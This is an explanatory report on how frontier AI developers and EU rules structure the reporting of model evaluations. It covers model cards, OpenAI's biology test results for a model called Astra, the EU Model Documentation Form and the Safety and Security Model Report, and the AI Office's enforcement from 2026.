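# Standardized templates for reporting frontier model evaluations

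## What an evaluation report contains and what a template can fix

In a model report, the developer of an AI model describes how it tested the model and what it concluded about the model's safety. Developers also call this document a "system card" or "model card", and they usually publish it alongside the model. For the most capable models, called frontier models, much of the report covers dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that could help cause severe harm, such as coach a beginner through producing a pathogen or break into well-defended computer systems. Outsiders often cannot rerun these tests because the questions or the tested version of the model are private, so they rely mostly on the report. Developers largely decide how much to include, and the amount varies a lot. Regulators, companies, outside evaluators and researchers have responded with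 forms, checklists and data formats that would make the reports more uniform.

The practice began with much smaller systems. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages, an idea they presented at a conference in January 2019. They were worried about bias such as that in commercial face recognition, which was found to make more errors on darker-skinned women only after the systems were in use. The proposed card had nine sections, running from basic details and intended use through metrics, data and results to ethical considerations and caveats, with results split by groups such as age, sex and skin type. Electronics makers' datasheets were one precedent. A stated aim was to let users compare models before choosing one, if the cards became standard. But developers could tailor the sections,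 and Mitchell, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that details of the training data might be impossible to provide.

Model cards spread anyway, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 of them. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalizing the next step, the system card, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact rather than from the model alone. Frontier developers now use the name "system card" for documents far longer than two pages.

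Evaluation reports have readers with different needs. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who work with evaluation results and asked what they were trying to decide. The technical evaluators wanted the settings they would need to rerun a test. The policy people, some of them at government agencies, wanted to know who had produced a number, whether they could rely on it for a decision and what the main caveat was. They had little time to work that out from technical detail. Companies that build on somebody else's model also read these reports. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that users of freely downloadable models tend to find disclaimers in the safety section, such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of the tests behind them.

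### From threat scenario to release decision

An evaluation begins with a threat scenario, a description of how somebody could cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes the process in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Developers choose a risk domain, work out scenarios with experts in the field, and build tests from them. They then weigh the results to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer says it needs further safeguards.

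OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model report for a model released in September 2026, lets a reader follow one biology test, TroubleshootingBench, most of the way along this path. The scenario is a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the novice's main obstacles is laboratory work, especially the tacit knowledge that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down, so it tests whether the model has that knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum calls this design a bottleneck assessment. (A developer can also compare the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe enough, which is quicker, or have novices act out a long stretch of the scenario with and without the model, which is slower and closer to the real thing.)

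For the test, scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics wrote down laboratory procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps so that the model could not simply have read it online. For each procedure they wrote three questions, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. The model has to find the mistake and correct it. After other experts reviewed the set, it contained 52 procedures and 156 questions. The card includes all of this information, but the text of the entry contains no sample question, so readers cannot judge the difficulty from it.

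The card gives much less detail on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that a tester uses to get the model's best performance. OpenAI says only in general terms, for all its capability tests, that it tried a variety of methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and that the scores are a lower bound on what the model could do. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps. The TroubleshootingBench entry gives no further detail on the prompt, the tools or the number of attempts.

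Astra scored 48.44%. The questions call for short written answers, so a person or another model had to mark them, but the entry does not identify the marker. Readers also cannot reconstruct the score. 48.44% of 156 questions is about 75.6 questions, which suggests partial credit, an average over several runs or a smaller set of questions, and the entry does not specify which. OpenAI trains its models to decline some biology requests, and a refusal hides an ability without removing it, so the company also computes a second score, 63.46%, that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

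Neither percentage is very informative without a baseline, the human or earlier-model score to which the developer compares a result. Twelve independent experts with doctorates took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as the baseline. With twelve people, that is roughly the third-best score, so the baseline depends heavily on who took the test. The entry omits how long the experts had, what they could look up and whether each answered all 156 questions.

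OpenAI treats the 36.4% as the test's "indicative threshold", which is a score on a single test, unlike a capability threshold, which is described in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's general wording, in which a model at the High level has capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and one at the Critical level presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat without ready precedent. Deciding whether a model's scores mean it fits one of these descriptions takes judgment. OpenAI ran four tests for the High level in biology and counts Astra above the indicative threshold on three, but that count depends on how refusals are scored. On one of the three, a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63.33% against a threshold of 80%, and it passes, with 90%, only if refusals count as successes.

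The last step is the release decision. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution and to keep the safeguards for that level. It added that two of the three tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies with human participants could still change the conclusion. Anthropic made a similar judgment about Claude Mythos 5.1, placing it above its CB-1 threshold (meaningful help in making a known weapon, for someone with basic technical training) and below CB-2 (replacing the rare experts needed for a novel weapon). It held that view "with some uncertainty" and released the related Claude Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards it had already used for an earlier model.

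Some gaps in these reports are justified because publishing a question about a dangerous pathogen could help an attacker. For those cases, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends an attestation, in which the developer shows the details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that party's statement that it has seen them. Other omissions, such as the number of attempts per question, seem harder to justify on safety grounds.

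### Four kinds of instrument

A template is a document with fixed fields for the developer to fill in, such as the EU's Model Documentation Form. The narrower the fields, the more the template can guarantee about what gets reported. A free-text field headed "Elicitation" guarantees only that the developer will write something about elicitation. If a field for "attempts per question" accepts only a whole number, the developer has to give a specific figure, but the field leaves out details that a single number can't express, for example if a tester gave the model extra attempts on only the hard questions.

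A content list specifies what a report must contain but not its layout, units or level of detail, so two companies can satisfy the same list with very different documents. The EU's requirements for the Safety and Security Model Report are a content list. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice give this report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

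An outside reader can use a grading checklist to mark each item in a finished report as present, partly present or missing. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote for chemical and biological tests, is one such checklist, and it comes with a template that developers can use while writing their reports. The marks cover only the reporting, so a developer can earn full marks for a report on a badly designed test if it describes the test well enough for a reader to spot the flaws.

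A machine-readable schema specifies the names, types and permitted values of data fields, so that software can read and check every record. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a schema that stores each test run as a single structured file. A program checks the required fields before the file enters a shared database. One field records whether a lower number is better, because 0.31 is a good score on a measure of toxic language but a poor one on a coding test. A human reader would probably work that out from context, but software can't reliably do so. The schema has few required fields so that the database can accept older results with missing details.

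All four instruments affect what a developer writes down, but none requires it to use the same questions, number of attempts or baseline as its competitors.

### Comparable disclosure and comparable results

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, test their models on the same 100 virology questions and fill in the same template. In the field "Score and elicitation", Alder enters 52%, "with prompting and tools where relevant". Birch enters 61% and adds that it tested a version of the model without refusal training, which could search the web and had ten attempts at each question, only one of which had to be correct. Both companies have filled in the field, but a reader cannot meaningfully compare the scores because Alder's entry does not specify these conditions.

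Now Alder revises its entry to state that it allowed one attempt per question and no web search, tested the version that customers get, and marked refusals as wrong. The two reports are now a comparable disclosure, meaning that both give the same item of information in enough detail for a reader to set them side by side. The scores are still not a comparable result, which requires conditions so similar that the difference between the scores reflects the models. These conditions differ in four ways.

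The ten attempts alone could account for the whole gap and more. If a model has a chance *p* of answering a question correctly in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then its chance of at least one correct answer in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. For *p* = 0.09 that comes to 0.61. So Birch's 61% could come from a model that would score about 9% under Alder's rule of one attempt, where Alder's own model scored 52%. (Real attempts at the same question are not independent, and some questions are harder than others, so the true effect would usually be smaller. But extra attempts can only push the score up.)

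Alder's revision left the scores unchanged, but it let readers see that the nine-point difference is no evidence that Birch has the more capable model. If both companies had instead used identical conditions without reporting them, their results would have been comparable, but readers could not have known it.

Batzner and colleagues cite the language model LLaMA 65B, which has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The exam was nominally the same, and the difference came from the software that ran it. OpenAI warns readers against directly comparing Astra's scores on benchmarks of how safely it answers difficult requests with scores in OpenAI's own earlier system cards, because the graders, datasets and policies behind them change over time.

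Mitchell and colleagues hoped that a standard card would let people compare models. For frontier models and dangerous capabilities, the question is whether a reader can compare what developers put in the fields that their 2025 and 2026 reports share, or whether the reports have only the headings in common.

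## The EU Model Documentation Form, field by field

The Model Documentation Form has dates to enter, boxes to tick and blanks for text. It is part of the transparency chapter of the code of practice, and providers can download both from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the form as a Word file. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Some fields specify the number of significant figures, which makes the form a good example of what a template can achieve. It has no field for the results of a capability evaluation, so it is not a template for reporting evaluations, though people often describe it as one.

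### The legal duty

The form exists because of Article 53 of the EU's AI Act. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives two documentation duties to a provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Under paragraph 1(a), the provider must keep technical documentation of the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of ...", which the AI Office and national authorities can request. Under paragraph 1(b), it must give downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.

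Two annexes set the minimum contents. *Annex XI* is the list for the authorities. Its Section 1 applies to every provider and covers the model's intended tasks, use policy, release, architecture, number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), inputs and outputs, licence, design, training data, computing resources and energy consumption. Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones, and covers evaluation strategies and results, adversarial testing and the architecture of the surrounding system. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page gives the list for downstream providers, which overlaps with Section 1 but leaves out computing and energy and adds practical details such as software versions and maximum input size.

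Providers of models under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, are exempt from both duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

Companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show compliance. The European Commission lists 21 that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The final text of July 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, is from Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, who led the working group on transparency. It commits signatories to documenting all the information the form lists, but they don't have to use the form itself. For example, a signatory must record its model's parameter count to the stated precision, but can do so in a document of its own design.

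### From a table to a form

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had a table with a sentence or two on each item, followed by a question to readers about how to make the items more detailed. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added much more detail. Under that version, providers would have reported the share of their data that came from each source, the number and location of the people they paid to create data, the location of their hardware, and their estimated carbon emissions.

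Most of those items were gone by March 2025, when *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani) replaced the table with the first version of the form. The form introduced size bands, tick boxes, significant figures and recommended word counts.

The March form had one entry each for the amount of computation used in training, training time and dataset size. The July form split each into a precise figure for the AI Office and a rough one for national authorities. A promise to answer downstream providers "in a timely manner" became a 14-day limit. The March text required providers to keep old versions for ten years after withdrawing the model from the market, and the July text shortened this to ten years after the model entered the market. The biggest change was the removal of the March form's final group of fields, which covered models with systemic risk and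 included two fields about evaluation and adversarial testing.

### Who receives what, and when

The right-hand side of the form has three columns of checkboxes, one each for the AI Office, national competent authorities (the bodies that enforce the Act in each member state) and downstream providers. A cross in a column means that the field is for that recipient.

Model providers give downstream providers the fields meant for them without waiting for a request. Downstream providers can also ask for more information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their own product, or to meet their own legal duties. The model provider then has to reply within 14 days, unless the circumstances are exceptional.

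The authorities receive information from the form only when the AI Office requests it, so a national authority has to go through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it can cover only the items that are strictly necessary for that purpose. The drafters mainly had in mind an authority checking a high-risk AI system, such as one for screening job applicants, that one company has built on another company's model. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce them, including by requesting information, starts a year later. During that first year, a provider could therefore complete the form without giving it to the authorities.

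Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to respect trade secrets and other confidential business information in whatever they receive, and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. Providers do not have to publish any part of the form, although the code encourages them to consider doing so. Outside researchers will therefore usually not see the forms and cannot use them to compare two companies' models. The AI Office could compare them, but only after requesting the same item from both companies for a purpose that makes it strictly necessary.

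### The fields

The form's first fields are the provider's legal name, the model's name, the dates of its first release and its EU release, and the name of any earlier model it modifies. All three recipients get these. The authorities also get evidence that the model is authentic, such as a secure hash, a kind of digital fingerprint for a file.

The next section covers the model's properties. The provider describes the architecture in about 20 words for all recipients and the main design choices in about 100 words for the authorities. It ticks boxes for the kinds of input and output (text, images, audio, video) and gives their maximum sizes. It reports the total number of parameters to the AI Office with at least two significant figures. National authorities and downstream providers are told only which of eight bands the total falls in, the lowest ending at 500 million parameters and the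 highest starting at a trillion.

Under distribution and licences, the authorities get a list of the channels through which the model is available in the EU, the level of access each one gives (such as downloading the weights or only sending queries) and a link to the licence. Downstream providers get a list of the channels open to them and the type of licence. The provider also gives the AI Office and downstream providers a list of anything else it has released, such as training data or its evaluation code.

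The fields on use begin with a link to the acceptable use policy. The provider then describes the model's intended uses in about 200 words and the kinds of AI system it suits in up to 300. These fields go to both the authorities and downstream providers. Three more fields, on the technical means of integrating the model and on the hardware and software it needs, go only to downstream providers. The law is broader, as Annex XI lists the technical means of integration among the items for the authorities too. This difference probably matters little in practice, since signatories also agree to give the AI Office any additional information it needs for its tasks.

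Only the authorities, not downstream providers, receive the description of the training process. It includes about 400 words on the main stages, the methods and what the model is meant to optimise for, and another 200 on the reasons for key choices.

The data group is the longest. All three recipients see which types of data the provider used and where they came from. The form has boxes for web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data and data collected by other means. These categories are defined in a separate template for the public summary of training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that summary should help copyright holders find out what went into a model. The authorities also get the size of the dataset and descriptions of how the provider obtained the data, what the data cover, and how the provider checked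 for unsuitable sources and bias. All three recipients get a description of data curation, such as removing advertisements, because Annex XII lists curation as well.

The last two groups, both for the authorities, cover computing and energy. The provider reports how long training took, how many operations it used and how they were measured. It reports training energy in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, or "N/A" if it lacks critical information from its hardware supplier. It also gives a benchmark for the computation the model needs in use.

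The fillable *Model Documentation Form* recommends a length for fifteen fields. A provider that followed every recommendation would write about 3,000 words, much less than frontier developers publish in their system cards.

### One model, three levels of detail

Suppose a provider trained a model with 7.3 × 10^10 (73 billion) parameters on 5.4 × 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words), using 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Training took 70 days on about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and used 17,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. If the authorities request these items, the three recipients see the following.

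| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.3 × 10^10 | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Training computation | 2.4 × 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations | Nothing |
| Size of training data | 5.4 × 10^13 tokens | 5 × 10^13 tokens | Nothing |
| Training time | 7 × 10^1 days; 7 × 10^5 H100 days | 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Training energy | 1.7 × 10^4 MWh | 1.7 × 10^4 MWh | Nothing |

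Even the AI Office receives rounded numbers. At two significant figures, a parameter count of 73 billion means between 72.5 and 73.5 billion, which is precise enough for almost any regulatory purpose. National authorities receive only the order of magnitude for computation, and the form doesn't specify how to round it. A provider that used 2.4 × 10^25 operations would report 10^25 on any reading, but one that used 6 × 10^25 could report either 10^25, by dropping the leading digit, or 10^26, by rounding to the nearest power of ten.

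A national authority can also learn more from the rough figures than their imprecision suggests. A common rule of thumb puts a language model's training computation at about six operations per parameter per token. If a provider reported 50 to 100 billion parameters and 5 × 10^13 tokens (rounded, so between 4.5 and 5.5 × 10^13), the authority could estimate that training took roughly 1.4 to 3.3 × 10^25 operations. This works only for models that use all their parameters on every token, but for those it recovers much of the precision that the drafters removed.

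### Which fields make disclosures comparable

If Alder and Birch, the two imaginary companies with the virology test, also fill in this form, some of their entries will be comparable almost automatically. For example, if both enter a release date, tick "audio" as an input or report their parameter counts to two significant figures, the AI Office can compare those entries without asking further questions.

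Parameter bands always fit into a table, but they put models with 110 billion and 480 billion parameters in the same band and separate models with 99 billion and 101 billion. Even an exact total can mislead, because many models now use only some of their parameters for each token, so two models of equal size can need very different amounts of computation to run. The second draft of the form had an entry for the number of parameters active in use, which would have shown this difference, but the final form does not.

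Tick boxes have a similar weakness. If synthetic data made up 1% of Alder's training data and 60% of Birch's, both entries would show the same tick for "synthetic data". The second draft's entry for the share of data from each source would have helped most here.

Several numerical fields depend on choices the form leaves to the provider. For dataset size, the provider chooses the unit, so one provider can count tokens and another documents. For computation in use, the provider chooses the task and the hardware. If one provider reports the operations needed to generate 100,000 tokens and another reports those for 1,000, the second provider's model will appear to need about a hundredth of the computation. Providers have to describe the task, so the AI Office can see this difference and adjust for it, but only partly, because the computation per token also depends on factors such as the length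 of the text the model is processing.

Reporting of training computation and energy could eventually become more uniform. Article 53 lets the Commission adopt delegated acts (a kind of secondary legislation) that set measurement methods for both, explicitly to make documentation comparable and verifiable. Without such an act, each provider describes its own method. Alder might count only the final training run, while Birch includes the experiments that led up to it. Both would report to two significant figures, but the difference between their numbers might still come from what they counted. In the terms of the virology example, their disclosures would be comparable if both described their methods properly, but their results would not.

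The free-text fields guarantee the least. For intended uses, a provider may describe either what the model is for or what it prohibits. Alder can write 200 words on translation and customer support, Birch can write 200 words on banned uses, and both have completed the field correctly with almost nothing in common. The field on suitable AI systems offers the same choice. For the training process, the drafters included a sample answer of just under 80 words. In it, the model learns to predict the next word from a large body of text and then trains further on human preferences. Apart from the number of passes through the data, that description would fit a great many language models. Between March and July the drafters doubled the recommended length of this field to 400 words, which leaves room for a more informative answer but does not require one. (Critics of such forms complain that they invite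 empty answers.)

### No field for evaluation results

The form covers evaluation only indirectly. Providers describe the data they used for "training, testing, and validation" and mention their evaluation code if they have released it. OpenAI could perhaps include the questions from TroubleshootingBench, its biology test, in its count of testing data, but the form has no field for Astra's score, the experts' baseline, the elicitation or the threshold.

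The first draft of the form had a row headed "Testing process and results thereof", which applied to all providers and required those that had done no testing to say so. In the second draft, this row became a description of all tests and test results. Both rows cited Article 53(1)(a) as their legal basis because the phrase "results of its evaluation" appears there but not in Section 1 of Annex XI. In March 2025, Oliver and Bommasani limited the subject to models with systemic risk. Their "Evaluation" field covered criteria, metrics, results and the method for finding limitations, which is close to the wording of Section 2. The July version omitted the field.

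The final chapter gives a legal reason for the split. Oliver and Bommasani limit the transparency chapter to the duties that apply to all providers, which they identify as Section 1 of Annex XI plus Annex XII. Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk, so it belongs in the safety chapter, which only the providers of those models need to sign. The March wording also suggests a practical reason. The fields on evaluation and adversarial testing covered only what was not already in the Safety and Security Model Report, so a provider would have had to describe its tests across two documents, and the AI Office would have had to combine them.

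Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter now covers what the deleted fields covered. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the drafting group's vice-chairs, reproduces the text. Signatories keep a detailed description of their model evaluations, "including their results and strategies", and give it to the AI Office on request. Like the rules for the Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office receives without asking, the measure lists what to include but sets no units, word counts or significant figures. The EU therefore specifies the precision of a parameter count much more tightly than that of a dangerous capability score.

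xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has made no commitment about the fields of the Model Documentation Form and has to show compliance with the transparency duties in another way. It has still committed to documenting its evaluations, because evaluation reporting was moved from the form to the safety chapter.

The form's reputation as an evaluation template is understandable. The introduction to the final chapter presents it as a single place for the information required under Article 53 and Annexes XI and XII, and Annex XI includes evaluation results. The chapter doesn't explain until two pages later that the safety chapter covers Section 2 of Annex XI. Under the March draft, the form was also an evaluation template for models with systemic risk, and this remained the case until July.

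The split leaves a gap for models without systemic risk. Article 53(1)(a) mentions evaluation results for every provider, but the provider of an ordinary model can complete the whole form without reporting any, and the safety chapter does not apply to it. One can defend this on the grounds that the article makes the annex the minimum and Section 1 of the annex doesn't mention results. The AI Office can also request additional information. Downstream providers face a similar gap, even when the model carries systemic risk. The law entitles them to a good understanding of the model's capabilities, but the form gives them no capability measurements, and Measure 10.1 serves only the AI Office. A company that wants test results before building on a model has to request them and show that it needs them, and the code doesn't specify a format for the response.

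## The EU Safety and Security Model Report: required contents without a form

A company that signs the safety chapter of the Code of Practice agrees to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each of its models with systemic risk. This report includes the evaluation results that have no place in the Model Documentation Form. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists the required contents in Commitment 7 of the chapter, which has seven "measures" and is about four pages long. The list is demanding and in some places requires much more than OpenAI published about Astra, but it specifies only the contents, so each company designs its own document.

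Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model's architecture, capabilities and training, how it differs from the company's other models, and how people use it or probably will, including to build and check other AI models. The company also provides the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts).

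Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks of release are acceptable and how large a safety margin it left. The company must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. Finally, it must list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, which makes the justification easier to check later. If Alder, the imaginary company from the virology example, writes that the risk is acceptable because its model cannot control laboratory equipment, it has to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable once a customer connects the model to a robotic lab.

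Measure 7.3, by far the longest, covers how the company identified and estimated the risks, what its tests found, and what it has done to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Every signatory must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The company also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, which it would not want competitors to read.

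Under Measure 7.4, the company attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers. If no outside evaluator took part, the company must justify that. Measure 7.5 covers anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a more efficient training technique or written reasoning that is harder for people to follow.

### Test results, samples and resources

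Points (e) to (g) of Measure 7.3(1) are the closest the EU comes to a template for dangerous capability evaluations. Under point (e), the company provides "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". It describes the tasks, how it ran and scored the tests, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It also compares scores across model versions and test settings, and with human baselines where they exist.

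OpenAI's public entry on TroubleshootingBench, Astra's biology test, would fall short of this because it doesn't explain the marking or the elicitation for that test. Point (e) might add little on the human baseline, since it requires a comparison with the human scores but not a description of the conditions under which the experts worked. OpenAI's filed report may contain much more than its public card.

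The comparison across test settings could be especially useful. Birch, Alder's competitor, gave its model ten attempts at each question. If Birch also ran the test with one attempt, it would have to report both scores, and the AI Office could compare the single-attempt score with Alder's. But the measure doesn't require Birch to run the test with one attempt.

An appendix requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods and to match both the skills of the people who might misuse the model in the given scenario and the tools the model will probably have in normal use. This standard depends on the scenario, which the company writes itself. If Alder's scenario features a lone novice and Birch's features a well-funded group, Birch has to work harder to draw out its model's abilities, even though both companies have followed the appendix.

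Point (f) requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a question-and-answer test, that means five questions with the model's answers, while for a test in which the model works on its own for hours, it could mean five complete records of what the model did. The company must also include any particular record that matters for understanding a risk. Samples let the AI Office judge how hard the questions are and whether the marking is sensible, which it can't do from a summary score.

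Because the samples are random, a company can't simply show its most reassuring examples, but five samples can easily miss a common problem. The gap between Astra's two scores on TroubleshootingBench suggests that it refused about 15% of the questions. If so, the probability that five random answers include at least one refusal is 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56%. For a marking error that affects one answer in ten, the probability is 41%, and a reader would need 29 samples to raise it to 95%. The AI Office can ask for a larger set, so the five samples are most useful for deciding where to ask for more. The measure also doesn't specify how to draw the samples. If a model had ten attempts at a question, a company could draw from all ten or only from the best.

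Under point (g), the company describes the access and resources its own testers and the independent external evaluators had. A weak result may only mean that the testers had little time or a heavily safeguarded version of the model. According to guidance in the appendix, testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough computing budget to repeat runs, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators can also send their own account directly to the AI Office, so the office doesn't have to rely on the company's description of how it treated them.

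### Deadlines and updates

Suppose Alder releases a model in the EU on Monday 1 February 2027. Alder must give the AI Office its Safety and Security Model Report by that day, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office believes Alder is acting in good faith, Alder can take up to 15 more business days, until 22 February.

In that case Alder must still send an interim report without delay, but the report only has to cover the reasons for release (Measure 7.2) and changes to the risk landscape (Measure 7.5). The test results, elicitation and samples fall under Measure 7.3, so Alder's model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office receives them. Alder would presumably cite some results in its justification, but it could choose which ones.

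Alder must also update its report whenever it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined its justification. Examples include new capabilities, access to new tools, a serious incident or near miss, and better test methods that cast doubt on the original results. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, Alder must finish the update before releasing the changed version. In other cases, it must finish within "a reasonable amount of time" and then share the update within five business days of approving it internally.

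For its most capable models, Alder sends an update at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if Alder will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. For the last exemption, the model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not raise any materially different risk scenario. Every update has a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. The changelog should make it fairly easy for the AI Office to follow one company's reporting over time, but nothing comparable helps it compare two companies' reports.

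Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, may give less detail "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". This probably matters little for now, since few small companies can afford to train models with systemic risk. On the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

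### What companies decide for themselves

Each company defines its own risk tiers, the levels against which it judges whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and to include at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds could both meet these conditions. If the companies use them in their filings, the AI Office will read that one model is High in biology and that another is above CB-1 but below CB-2, and it would have to work out for itself how the two scales relate.

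Risk estimates vary even more. Under Measure 3.4, companies estimate the probability and severity of harm in qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative terms. Alder could call its model's risk "moderate", while Birch could report a 1–3% chance of €1–5 billion in damage. Samwald and colleagues give both formats as acceptable examples. The AI Office could not tell from these entries which company thinks its model is more dangerous, or which model actually is more dangerous.

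Even the word "relevant" leaves room for judgment. If Alder ran eight virology tests and decided that three were irrelevant to the risk, it could leave those three out of its report.

Measure 10.1 partly makes up for this. Each signatory has to keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations and of the model's architecture, safeguards and integration into larger systems for at least ten years after the model's release. It also has to keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and its reasons for choosing particular methods. The AI Office can request all of this, so it could find out about Alder's three missing tests, but only if it knew or suspected that there was something to ask about.

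Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this discretion hides important value judgments, because companies decide what counts as relevant and how to describe it. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when it estimates Astra's abilities. She considers that choice defensible, but she points out that it reflects a preference for overestimating a danger over missing it, and that OpenAI's card presents it like any technical detail. Point (e) does require a company to describe its scoring, so a rule on refusals should appear in the filing. It doesn't require the company to explain why it preferred one kind of error to the other. (She wants the next version of the code to list the steps at which companies make such choices.)

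There is a reasonable case for leaving some things open. Samwald and colleagues describe safety methods as still evolving and want companies to improve on them. A form that named particular tests would also soon be outdated, as two of OpenAI's biology tests may already be. The case is much weaker for leaving open the number of attempts, the marker or the experts' time limit. Those details would stay useful even if every test changed, and a form could have a field for each.

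### No official form

The chapter includes no form for the Safety and Security Model Report, and the AI Office does not appear to have issued one by early December 2026. The chapter therefore remains the main official guidance on what the report must contain. When the drafters finished their work in July 2025, they recommended that the AI Office publish continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops.

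The Commission has written forms for other documents under the AI Act, including a template, published in November 2025, for reporting serious incidents that involve models with systemic risk. Under Measure 9.2 of the code, incident reports cover nine items, including the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

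The Commission is also consulting on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some organisations will have to complete before they use high-risk AI systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the template will be mandatory and that the Commission plans to turn it into an automated online tool.

Incidents are easier to put into a form than risk assessments. Most incidents have a date, a victim and a cause, whereas a justification for releasing a model can be structured in many ways. A company with two days to report an incident also needs to know exactly what to enter. The case for a form also depends on the number of reports. With 5 to 15 providers, officials could probably read every filing closely and follow up by telephone. But the drafters warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the amount of training computation above which the Act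 presumes systemic risk. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 officials work on AI safety. If they had to compare hundreds of differently organised reports, a form would save them a lot of work.

### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year of the rules, the AI Office relied on cooperation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discussed risk assessment with providers, and presents them as still the preferred first tool. The results seem to have been mixed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an official complained in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information.

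Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models itself, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can also face fines for incomplete or misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

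The first formal requests went out on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) counts more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links that number to a separate set of copyright requests, so most of the recipients may have received questions only about copyright.

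Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent the safety requests to some developers of the most advanced models, but she did not name them. The Commission asked how the developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, how they act on outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. She said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

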